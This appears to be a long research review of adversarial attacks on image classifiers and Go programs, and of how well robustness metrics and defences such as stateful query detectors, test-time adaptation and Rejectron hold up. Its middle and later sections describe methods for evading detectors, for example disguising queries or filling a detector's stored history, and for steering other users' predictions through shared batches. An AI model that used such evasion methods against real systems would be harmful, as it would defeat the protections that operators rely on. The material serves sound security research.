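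Across the 17 models, the team found no significant relationship between robust accuracy on the benchmark and agreement with people. Among the original four, Swin-L had a robust accuracy of 62.3% and ResNet-101 had 42.2%. But when the team tested each model only on pictures made to target the other three, ResNet-101 agreed with people more often than Swin-L did.

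## What do attacks on working systems look like?

Papers on norm-ball defences often open with a threat to a real system, such as a self-driving car that misreads a stop sign. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues examined the usual examples and asked whether the attacker in each would choose to make a small change to a random starting point. Each time they found an easier option, and several of these don't involve machine learning.

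The stop sign is the most common example. Someone who wants cars to drive straight through a junction can cover the sign with a picture of a different sign, put a bag over it or knock it down. Knocking it down works against every classifier, in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the designers of a self-driving car have to plan for missing signs. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that those designers would want a classifier that handles tiny changes better but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

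Attackers in the other cases also have better options than the attacks researchers study. Malware authors can rewrite their code however they like as long as it still works, so they have no reason to start from a random existing program and alter a few features. Spammers compose their messages from scratch. At a checkpoint, a disguise that fools both the guard and the software is more useful than patterned glasses that fool only the software.

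Human checks also limit what a subtle change can achieve, because a change too small for people to notice doesn't affect their judgement. If a cash machine reads a larger amount than the one written on a cheque, a bank teller who looks at the image will see the real amount and reverse the payment.

Gilmer and colleagues described their scenarios as sketches. Their argument depends on what a sensible attacker would do, so it needs to be checked against real systems and attackers.

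### Adversarial stop signs on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested sticker attacks on commercial cars. They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, and built each one against two publicly available models. Then they drove four popular car models past the altered signs in an empty rooftop car park. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, source model, car and sign, each tested three times.

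The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, the same car missed the stop sign on all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had mostly tested transfer between academic models. The original figures also predicted poorly which attacks would work. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, never succeeded, while one of the two that did had a reported rate of 18.9%.

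The low average is reassuring only if the attacker can't choose the combination. An attacker who can test stickers on a car of the same model can keep the ones that work and discard the rest. (Three successes in three runs is thin evidence of reliability, though. A sticker that worked 37% of the time would do that about once in twenty.)

The team also found that three of the four cars store each sign they detect until they pass its location, even if the sign has been out of sight for a minute. An attack that hides a sign from one of these cars therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an attack that makes the car register a false sign only has to succeed once.

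If a car remembers every sign it detects and has ten independent chances to detect one, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each chance succeeds overall only 35% of the time, while a false sign that works 10% of the time at each chance succeeds 65% of the time. Averaging over video frames would rank the hiding attack higher. When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, some attacks with success rates of roughly 50% to 90% on the older measures fell to 6.6% or less, even in white-box tests.

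### What attackers do in the field

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) looked for adversarial examples in the logs of a commercial phishing detector that uses several image classifiers to spot web pages imitating a company's site. The researchers restricted their search to the 40 sites that phishers imitated most in July 2022. The detector had given uncertain scores to 9,174 pages and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these to find 100 that looked like possible attempts at evasion. The pages they discarded were unlike anything in the training data.

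The 100 pages relied on simple visual tricks, such as altering or leaving out a logo or company name. Phishers have used some of these for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues thought it unlikely that any of the pages were made using gradient calculations, but acknowledged that they couldn't prove how an attacker had made a page.

The study's sample is also biased, because it contains only pages that received an uncertain score. A gradient attack that worked well would make the detector confidently accept a page, and that page would never reach the analysts. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common and partly effective, but weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare.

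Incident records also contain few adversarial attacks, but they have a similar weakness, since they include only what victims notice and choose to publish. In August 2022, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, held more than 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. By March 2026 the database had grown to 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier reports with newly collected ones and still had only 32 AI security incidents, many of which stemmed from neglect of ordinary security practice. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cited Apruzzese and colleagues for the point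 that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector.

An attacker with a good adversarial example may still have to beat more than a classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's owner Meta, describe four layers of defence against spam on Facebook. The first looks for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual patterns of activity. Only the fourth relies mainly on the kind of image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack. Spammers typically can't tell which layer blocked them, and the same post may get different responses at different times. A black-box attack that needs thousands of quick queries is likely to fail at the first layer, before the classifier's robust accuracy matters.

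Counting queries doesn't measure an attacker's effort very well either. In a 2021 contest, entrants tried to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners were two experts who made their last submission on day 42. The third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12. The team with 9,982 queries had probably automated most of its work, so its attack may have taken the least human effort.

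### How much access do outsiders have?

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who build AI systems what outsiders could do with those systems. A white-box attacker needs access to the model itself and a way to submit inputs. Only 4.1% of respondents said that outsiders had both, while 34.6% said that outsiders could submit inputs, whether or not they had access to the model.

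The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could make. The table compares the answers with the minimum number needed in 11 papers on black-box attacks.

| Queries | Share of respondents who allow this many | Attack papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
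| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the papers study a range of query counts that few respondents reported. In practice, systems tend to allow outsiders no queries, very few, or as many as they like. Systems that allow unlimited queries are the most exposed to an attacker who searches for one mistake and repeats it. A limit of 99 queries may not stop this attacker, since a model with a clean error rate of 2% would make at least one mistake on 99 ordinary examples 86% of the time.

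These figures rely on what respondents said about access to their systems, and nobody tested those answers by attacking the systems. They also leave out insiders, who may have far more access. Still, they suggest that the white-box attacker assumed in most robust accuracy scores is rare, and that some attackers have a freedom those scores don't account for.

### One method, many uses

Fraud cases show that an attacker who finds something that works can use it repeatedly. The Daily Beast reported that, according to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man wore a curly orange wig to trick ID.me, an identity-checking company that uses face recognition, into accepting forged driving licences from several states. The US Department of Justice said he filed at least 180 fraudulent unemployment claims with California between October 2020 and December 2021.

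Some of those claims may not have gone through the face check. If a forged licence showed the same man in the same wig, the software may have matched the two faces correctly. In that case, the mistake was trusting the licence, and high robust accuracy in the face matcher would not have helped.

A method can also spread from one attacker to many. *Creator of 'OnlyFake' Pleads Guilty in $1.2 Million Digital ID Fraud Scheme* (Truță, 2026) describes a website that produced more than 10,000 forged identity documents between 2021 and 2024, including driving licences for all 50 US states. Some of these documents may have failed the checks they were meant to pass. But separate buyers' attempts are not statistically independent, because an identity check that accepts one document from the site will probably accept others made the same way.

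### Beating a superhuman Go program

The clearest evidence on repeated attacks comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and is far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

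The attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position, which let it predict KataGo's replies when it looked ahead, but it had no access to the weights. It started against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

The attacker's first strategy was to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This strategy won 99.9% of games against KataGo without look-ahead search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in a new test.

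When trained again against the repaired version, the attacker found a different strategy. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The table shows how the strategy did as KataGo examined more positions before each move.

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
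|---|---|---|
| No search, with the passing rule | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096, with the passing rule | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096, without the rule | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million, without the rule | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million, without the rule | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching ten million takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Yet the attacking program is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs.

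People can use the strategy too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would normally be almost certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against several other leading Go programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The attacking program, trained only on KataGo, won just 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

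Finding the strategy took about 2,200 days of computation on a single graphics processor, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Few phishers would put in that much. But only the first attacker has to, since a strong player can learn the strategy from game records. Evidence that most attackers use low-effort tricks is therefore a poor guide to what they'll do once someone else has done the computation.

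Wang and colleagues contrast their attack with a 2022 experiment by Lan and colleagues, which is closer to the norm-ball game. In that experiment, adding two carefully chosen moves to a board could make KataGo play badly when it examined fewer than 50 positions per move. Wang and colleagues considered this unrealistic, because an attacker who could force an opponent's moves would have easier ways to win. Their own attacker followed the rules and controlled only its own moves. It steered the whole game towards a position that KataGo misjudged, and it still won most games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

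### Attempts to repair the program

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, a new version of KataGo could beat the original attacker in all 50 games while examining only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against this version, and the attacker won 47% of 400 games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

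Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. In one, they trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the new KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbouring areas, which might make a large ring hard to recognise, while a vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly.

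All three defences lost to newly trained attackers.

| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | Not a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
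| Nine rounds of training | Ring, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, attacker trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker had almost no success once the defended program examined 4,096 positions, and ring attacks on the versions trained on ring positions won far less often than the original 97%. But the attackers often needed only a small fraction of the computation that went into the defended program. The attack in the first row used 6%, and the separately trained one used less than 5%.

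Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, differing in its size, its location or the stones inside it. People find all these versions about equally easy to defend against, but the program had to learn to defend against each one more or less from scratch.

The nine-round defence would have looked excellent in a test against known attacks. Each new version quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it trained on, with 256 positions searched per move. In that experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore have some hope that training on a large enough collection of attacks would work, if researchers could find the attacks with less computation.

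Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. In other ways, though, Go should favour the defender, because the rules allow only a limited set of moves, the program is already superhuman, and it trains by playing against an opponent that is trying to win. Despite these advantages and its excellent average performance, the program still failed in a repeatable way.

### When the average is the right measure

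The expectimax metric does fit Goodfellow's guarded entrance, where an intruder in patterned glasses risks arrest on every try. Goodfellow argues that a low error deters such attempts, and a simple calculation makes this precise. Let e be the expectimax error, here the share of people who could get in with the right glasses. Let G be the value of getting in and C the cost of being caught. An intruder who can't rehearse, and has no special reason to expect success, should try only if

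$$eG>(1-e)C,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad e>\frac{C}{G+C}.$$

If an attacker values getting in nine times as much as avoiding arrest, the threshold is a 10% chance of success. Reducing the error from 20% to 5% would then make the attempt not worth the risk, even though the true worst-case error is still 100%.

Rehearsal on a copy of the system weakens the deterrent. Suppose the attackers have n possible intruders whose faces are unrelated. The chance that at least one of them can get in is

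$$1-(1-e)^n.$$

With an error rate of 5% and 20 candidates, the chance that the system misclassifies at least one of them is 64%. The metric still has some value here, because the group needs someone with both the right face and the skills for the mission. Goodfellow calls this a mitigating factor, not a complete defence.

His forged-media detector is at the other extreme. A failed upload from an anonymous account has almost no consequences for the attacker, so C is close to zero and any error rate above zero makes an attempt worthwhile. If the detector misses 1% of fakes, a propagandist needs 100 uploads on average and has a 95% chance of success within 300. Cutting the miss rate to 0.1% makes the search ten times longer, which is a minor obstacle if a program generates the images. Once an image gets through, the propagandist doesn't have to submit it again, because other people will share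 it.

An operator can make each try harder without changing the classifier. Facebook's checks for automation and fake accounts do this, which makes its situation more like the guarded entrance. For forged media, Goodfellow expects any such advantage to be temporary. With enough data and computation, forgers could in theory produce fakes that follow the same distribution as real images, and a detector that sees only the image would then do no better than chance. He suggests that cryptographically signing genuine media may be more useful in the long run than detecting fakes.

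## Can a defence that changes during use stop repeated attacks?

A defence that changes during use can stop an attacker from repeatedly exploiting the same mistake, at least in simple cases. Goodfellow showed this in the 2019 paper with a model that stores every input and abstains when one is repeated. Since then, researchers have built detectors that compare queries, models that adjust to each batch of inputs, and an algorithm with a proof. Few of them have tested their defences against an attacker who can resubmit an input that the model got wrong.

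Developers normally train a model, test it and then freeze its parameters, because training updates can ruin a model and nobody can yet verify in advance that a training algorithm will keep producing good ones. But if the parameters never change, an attacker who finds a mistake today can still exploit it tomorrow. To solve this "sitting duck" problem, Goodfellow argues that the model has to become a moving target, an idea he borrows from traditional computer security.

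### A model that remembers its inputs

Goodfellow presents the memorising model as a toy example. Suppose an attacker makes m submissions, of which u are different from one another. The model abstains on the repeats, so only the u new inputs can cause errors. If the attacker draws these from the ordinary distribution, the model gets a share r of them wrong on average, which gives

$$\text{share of errors}=\frac{ru}{m}\;\le\;r.$$

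The table applies this to the CIFAR-10 classifier with r = 0.02 and an attacker with 10,000 submissions. The last column is for a model that answers repeats with a random label instead of abstaining.

| Attacker's strategy | Fixed model | Abstains on repeats | Random label on repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a mistake, then repeat it | 99.5% | 0.01% | 89.6% |
| Submit a new image every time | 2% | 2% | 2% |
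| Repeat the first image, right or wrong | 2% | 0.0002% | 90% |

The attacker's best strategy against the model that abstains is never to repeat anything, and this causes no more errors than ordinary use would. To limit errors to 5%, a developer needs a clean error rate of about 1 in 97,000 with a fixed model, but 5% is enough with a model that has memory.

The attacker can still alter each new image before submitting it. If the attacker must use a fresh random image each time, the error can rise as high as the expectimax error. The metric therefore describes attacks on a model with a good memory better than attacks on the fixed models that researchers usually use it to evaluate.

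Abstaining is acceptable in some applications, such as a spam filter that can treat any message it abstains on as spam. For systems that must always answer, Goodfellow suggests the random label, and writes that it reduces the error rate to 1/k with k classes. That figure is right only for a targeted attack, where the attacker needs one particular label and has a 1/k chance of getting it. In an untargeted attack, any of the k − 1 wrong labels will do, so the error rate on repeats is (k − 1)/k, the figure Goodfellow gave in his talk that May. For CIFAR-10, the two rates are 10% and 90%.

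Random labels also let an untargeted attacker succeed without searching. The attacker can submit any image twice, and the second answer will be wrong 90% of the time even if the first was right.

### Honest repeats, near-copies and stocks of mistakes

Ordinary users repeat inputs too. In Goodfellow's example, two people receive the same legitimate e-mail and each asks the server whether it is spam. The server abstains the second time, and if the filter treats abstention as spam, the second person loses the message. An attacker could then submit a legitimate message first so that the filter blocks it for everyone else. A standard benchmark wouldn't reveal this problem because its images rarely repeat.

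The model also has no way to get the right answer for an input it has stored. Goodfellow suggests asking a person to label suspicious inputs, which would let the model answer correctly when those inputs are repeated.

An attacker can get around exact matching with tiny changes. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and raising or lowering any one of them by one brightness level gives about 6,000 new images. The model would probably misclassify most of these as well. The defence could also reject approximate matches, but then the model would abstain on more legitimate inputs that happen to look alike.

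A white-box attacker can defeat the memory without near-copies by collecting different mistakes offline and submitting each one once. With r at 0.02, the attacker would have to test about 500,000 ordinary images to find enough mistakes for 10,000 submissions, or far fewer if the attacker altered the images. The memorising model can't prevent this because its changes are predictable. Goodfellow hoped for a defence that changes unpredictably enough for a white-box attacker's knowledge to go out of date, which he called "white fading to black box".

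He doubted that changing the model would be enough by itself, because he thought a defence probably fails if any one of its necessary components is missing. He expected that the defence would also need abstention and a limit on queries, so that attackers can't find weaknesses faster than updates remove them. If he is right, an experiment that adds only one component may show no benefit even when that component is necessary.

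### Detectors that compare queries

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built a detector that recognises near-copies, to catch attackers while they are searching for an adversarial example. A black-box search submits thousands of slightly different versions of one image.

1. A neural network converts each query into 256 numbers. Its training makes these numbers similar for shifted, rotated or brightened copies of the same image.
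2. The detector finds the 50 stored queries from the same account that are closest to the new one, and averages their distances.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the operator closes the account.

The team set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if they arrived in random order.

The defence was tested against two attacks that use only the model's labels. One estimates gradients from the labels of nearby images. It needed 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 detections. The other starts from an image of the target class and follows the boundary between classes towards the original image. It needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections. Both attacks triggered about one detection every 51 queries, which is close to the maximum rate for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. Both always succeeded eventually,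 but the attacker would have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one adversarial example.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner then tried to evade their own detector by disguising each query. The best disguise came from a neural network trained to produce very different versions of an image without changing its label. With this disguise, the gradient attack succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections on average. A simpler detector that compared raw pixels caught it only 12 times. If the detector kept the last 10,000 queries, the attacker could avoid detection by filling this history with random images. At Google's 2019 prices, that would cost about $1,500 per adversarial example, compared with about $20 for the best attack on an undefended model.

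These attacks are correlated, since each query depends on earlier answers, but the attacker still has to fool the model on a randomly chosen image, as in the expectimax game. Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that the detector doesn't stop an attacker who will accept any mistake. Their classifier was 92% accurate, so this attacker would need to try about 13 ordinary images to find a mistake, and those images look nothing like one another.

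The detector would eventually detect the repeated queries, but only after an account has made 50 earlier ones. An attacker could therefore submit the same misclassified input about 50 times from each account and cause 10,000 errors with about 200 accounts. That is fewer than the 288 accounts the boundary attack needs to fool the model once on a chosen image.

The detector also misses attacks prepared on another model, so the team combined it with a form of adversarial training. This raised the error rate on clean inputs from 7.8% to 14.6%, so an attacker trying unmodified inputs would need about 7 tries, rather than 13, to find one the model misclassifies.

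*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) presents a detector designed for attackers who have many accounts. It reduces each image to a set of short codes, called a fingerprint, and rejects any query whose fingerprint largely matches an earlier one. A one-way function produces the codes, so an attacker can't easily work out which changes would alter them. The detector caught four of the five attacks tested after two to six queries, and the fifth after fewer than 40 on average. It also rejected every further query that it recognised, which reduced the attacks' success rate to 0%. Against the earlier detector, which clears its history after each detection, persistent attackers succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

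Blacklight is close to a practical version of Goodfellow's memorising model. An exact repeat has the same fingerprint as the original, so Blacklight should reject it the first time it is resubmitted, whichever account it comes from. However, Li and colleagues assume that the operator clears the stored fingerprints periodically, perhaps every day or two, after which each mistake works once more. They also didn't test this kind of repetition. Their attacker starts from a given image and succeeds only by staying within a fixed distance of it.

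Later work has been less encouraging. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) concludes that these defences are not yet secure against black-box attacks. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that known attacks using only the model's labels can get past Blacklight.

Innocent users who send similar queries also remain a problem. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes these detectors as variations on one design, in which the operator stores past queries, measures similarity and acts when it exceeds a threshold. A stricter threshold catches better-disguised attacks but flags more innocent users. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* gives the example of stills from a security camera,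 which look almost identical.

The paper also reviews an alternative that flags accounts sending many images on which the model's two most likely labels are nearly tied. This avoids comparing images, but it would miss an attacker who repeatedly exploits a mistake the model makes confidently.

### Models that adapt to their inputs

Other researchers have tried changing the classifier itself. Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, cite Goodfellow's argument and propose a defence called dent, which adjusts a trained model to each batch of test images. Test images have no labels, so dent instead makes the model's predictions more confident. It does this by lowering their entropy,

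$$H=-\sum_{c}p_c\log p_c,$$

where p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and highest when all classes are equally likely. Dent changes only a small set of parameters that rescale and shift the signals inside the network. Because this happens after the attacker has submitted an image, Wang and colleagues say that the defender has the last move.

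Under AutoAttack, the stronger version of dent raised the robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 model from 59.5% to 82.3% and of another from 43.2% to 71.8%. But the attacker in these tests "cannot choose the inputs", so these are ordinary expectimax scores.

Dent also doesn't keep changing in Goodfellow's sense. It restores the original parameters after every batch and its update involves no randomness, so it is in effect a fixed model that takes a batch as input and always gives the same answers for the same batch. An attacker who finds a batch containing an input that dent still misclassifies after the update can reuse that batch indefinitely.

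Dent's expectimax scores didn't hold up either. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) re-tested dent on seven adversarially trained models with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Each row of the table shows one model's robust accuracy.

| Model alone | With dent, AutoAttack | With dent, stronger attacks | With dent, attacker also sets the order |
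|---|---|---|---|
| 58.0% | 78.8% | 59.3% | 50.3% |
| 57.3% | 80.1% | 58.4% | 51.8% |
| 54.9% | 76.5% | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| 53.6% | 75.9% | 55.8% | 48.7% |
| 51.8% | 77.2% | 54.2% | 48.1% |
| 42.4% | 69.7% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| 39.7% | 62.8% | 39.1% | 35.0% |

Under the stronger attacks, dent's gain was at most 2.4 points. Even a simple attack, projected gradient descent against the unadapted model, was almost as effective as any other, provided it searched for images that the model misclassified with high confidence.

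In the last column, the attacker collected up to 256 altered images, sorted them by class and sent them in that order. This made dent 2.5 to 7.7 points worse than no defence, probably because dent's objective also rewards predictions that are spread evenly over the classes. Sorting leaves each batch of 128 with only about half the classes, so the objective probably pushes some correct predictions towards classes missing from the batch. The experiment drops the assumption that inputs arrive independently, but the attacker still had to use every image once.

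Chen, Wu and colleagues also tested a defence called runtime masking and cleansing, which does carry its changes over from one input to the next. For each test image, it retrains the current model on the 1,024 most similar images in a stored training set. It scored 94.2% against AutoAttack images made for its base model, an undefended CIFAR-10 model.

To attack the defence properly, the team altered an image to fool the current model, then ran a copy of the defence to obtain the adapted model. They repeated these steps, each time altering the image to fool all the models collected so far. The resulting images tended to fool whatever model the adaptation produced, and accuracy fell to 8.0%. With an adversarially trained base model, the defence scored 39.6%, below the 44.3% that the base model achieved alone. These tests went through 1,000 random images in sequence, so they don't show how the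 defence would handle a repeated mistake.

Training a new network for each test batch, using random numbers the attacker couldn't know, worked better. It raised robust accuracy from 45.3% to 54.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.6% to 94.3% on MNIST. But adversarial training from scratch for every batch is hardly practical. Goodfellow's objection to random models would still apply if the networks differ only by chance, since the attacker could look for an image that fools most of them.

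*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined nine other defences that run an optimisation for each input. Most try to clean the image before classifying it, and the rest adjust the model or its internal signals. All nine were less robust than originally reported. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for the five that used an already robust base model.

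| Defence published by | Computation per image | Reported | Re-tested | Base model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and others, 2021 | 2 times | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Wu and others, 2021 | 46 times | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Alfarra and others, 2022 | 8 times | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Hwang and others, 2021 | 40 times | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Mao and others, 2021 | 407 times | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |

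Of the five defences that started from models with some robustness, four made the model less robust and the other had no effect. The remaining four started from models with almost no robustness. The best of these raised robustness to 33.7%, but it took 176 times the computation and still fell far short of ordinary adversarial training.

Part of the overstatement came from AutoAttack's default of returning the original image when it can't fool the model. Some researchers had run it on a robust base model and passed the results to their defence, so many of the images meant as attacks were unaltered. Croce and colleagues recommend passing on the failed attempts instead, since these may still fool the defence. Their own tests also use the expectimax score, with norm-ball changes to a fixed set of images, so they don't measure protection against repeated attacks.

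### Attacking the adaptation

Adaptation can also create a weakness that a fixed model doesn't have. If a shared service adapts to each batch, every input in the batch can influence every answer, including the answers other users get, whereas a fixed model's answer for one user's image normally doesn't depend on what other users have submitted.

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, May 2026) shows how an attacker can use this to control the answers that other users receive. The attacker chooses a target label and a trigger, such as a small patch that can be stuck on a physical object, then submits slightly altered images to the service. If another user's photograph in the same batch contains the trigger, the adapted model gives it the target label.

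The attacker can't see or change other users' images and doesn't know how the service adapts, but does have a copy of the original model. To prepare the attack, Nguyen and Nguyen simulate many batches from the attacker's own images. Some represent victims' images and carry the trigger, some carry the attacker's alterations, and the rest are unchanged. The alterations must push the predictions for the triggered images towards the target label without changing those for the unchanged images. These two aims conflicted in 99.9% of the optimisation steps, so the method prioritises the first.

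The attack succeeded on about 90% of the triggered images. The service's overall mix of predictions stayed close to normal, so an operator without true labels would have had little reason to suspect anything. Earlier attacks of this kind redirected whole classes or lowered overall accuracy, which is easier to notice.

The attack uses inputs that work together within a batch, so an expectimax test of one image at a time would miss it. The methods it targets were designed to help models handle natural changes such as blur or bad weather, but Dent borrows its objective from one of them. A defence that adapts to shared batches would face the same risk unless it limited one user's influence on another's answers.

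### A guarantee for arbitrary inputs

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) give a mathematical analysis of a defender that sees a whole batch of inputs before answering and may abstain. Seeing the batch helps because many copies of a repeated mistake are suspicious together, even though each copy may look normal on its own.

In this setting, the defender first trains a classifier h on n labelled examples drawn independently from a distribution P. A white-box attacker, who knows h and the defender's algorithm, then picks n test inputs. No perturbation set restricts the choice, so the inputs could all be copies of one that h misclassifies. Finally, the algorithm uses the test inputs, without their labels, to choose a region S where it accepts h's predictions.

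Their main theorem covers a slightly simpler case, in which the test inputs come independently from any distribution Q, however different from P. With high probability,

$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[x\notin S]\;+\;\Pr_{x\sim Q}[x\in S,\ h(x)\neq f(x)]\;\le\;\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\right).$$

The first term is the share of ordinary examples on which the algorithm abstains, and the second is the share of test inputs that it accepts and gets wrong. The function f gives the true labels, and the symbol Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The VC dimension d measures the flexibility of the class of possible classifiers as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A separate theorem gives similar bounds for the white-box attacker, where an abstention counts as false only if the input came from P and the attacker did not change it.

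The algorithm, called Rejectron, begins by accepting every input. It then looks for another classifier in the same class that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many test inputs. If it finds one, it stops accepting any input on which the two disagree. It repeats this until it finds no more such classifiers.

If an attacker submits only copies of one input that h misclassifies, the true function f agrees with h on the training examples and disagrees with it on every copy, so f is a classifier of the kind Rejectron searches for. Rejectron can't stop while h is wrong on a large share of the accepted inputs. It also rejects little ordinary data, because the regions it removes contain few training examples.

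This protection requires a lot of data. When training and test examples come from the same distribution, the usual error bound is about d/n. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, and ignoring the hidden factors, the usual bound is 0.1% and the new bound is about 3%. Reducing the new bound to 0.1% would take ten million examples. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in this setting.

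The bound also doesn't limit abstentions on the test inputs themselves. If Q and P don't overlap, the algorithm may reject the whole batch. The bound limits the share of errors rather than their number, so an attacker could hide a few copies of a misclassified input in every batch. A service that must answer immediately could only run the algorithm afterwards, for example once a day to flag suspicious images for inspection.

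The proof assumes that f belongs to the class of classifiers and that the true labels don't change between training and use. If the best classifier in the class has an error rate of η on both distributions, no algorithm can guarantee a total of errors and abstentions below roughly √η. If η is 1%, for example, that total could be about 10%. The efficient version also needs a procedure that finds the best-fitting classifier in the class, which nobody can guarantee for a deep network.

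Goldwasser and colleagues tested repetition directly. They trained a classifier on handwritten lower-case letters, then repeated the test letters it got wrong many times in the test set. A variant called URejectron, which needs no labels, kept accuracy high while rejecting mostly the repeated letters. They describe this as a simple proof of concept.

Chen, Wu and colleagues tested URejectron with a ResNet-18 on photographs of traffic signs. Half of each test batch consisted of adversarial examples. URejectron worked as intended against images made with projected gradient descent, but it let through images from another well-known attack, which caused many errors. It also rejected every ordinary photograph that the team had brightened slightly, although the classifier classified 98.9% of them correctly.

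These failures don't contradict the theorem. Its guarantee of acceptance doesn't cover brightened photographs, because they don't come from the training distribution. The VC dimension of a ResNet-18 is also almost certainly far greater than the number of training images (63,000), which would put the error bound above 100%.

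## Which other measures have been tried?

Researchers who built defences that change during use mostly scored them with the expectimax metric, which can't measure whether a defence stops attacks from being repeated. Several other measures either give the attacker more freedom than expectimax does or replace the attacker with random chance.

### A contest that one mistake could lose

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed the strictest measure, a contest in which a single confident mistake breaks a model. The model looks at an image and answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Let U be the set of all images that people agree are clearly one or the other, and y(x) the label people give. A defence fails if

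$$\max_{x\in U}\ \mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y(x)\ \text{and}\ f(x)\neq\text{abstain}\}=1.$$

The formula contains no average or perturbation set. When Google announced the contest in September 2018, Brown and Olsson (2018) explained in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* that an attacker could photograph a bird, render one with 3D software or generate one with another model.

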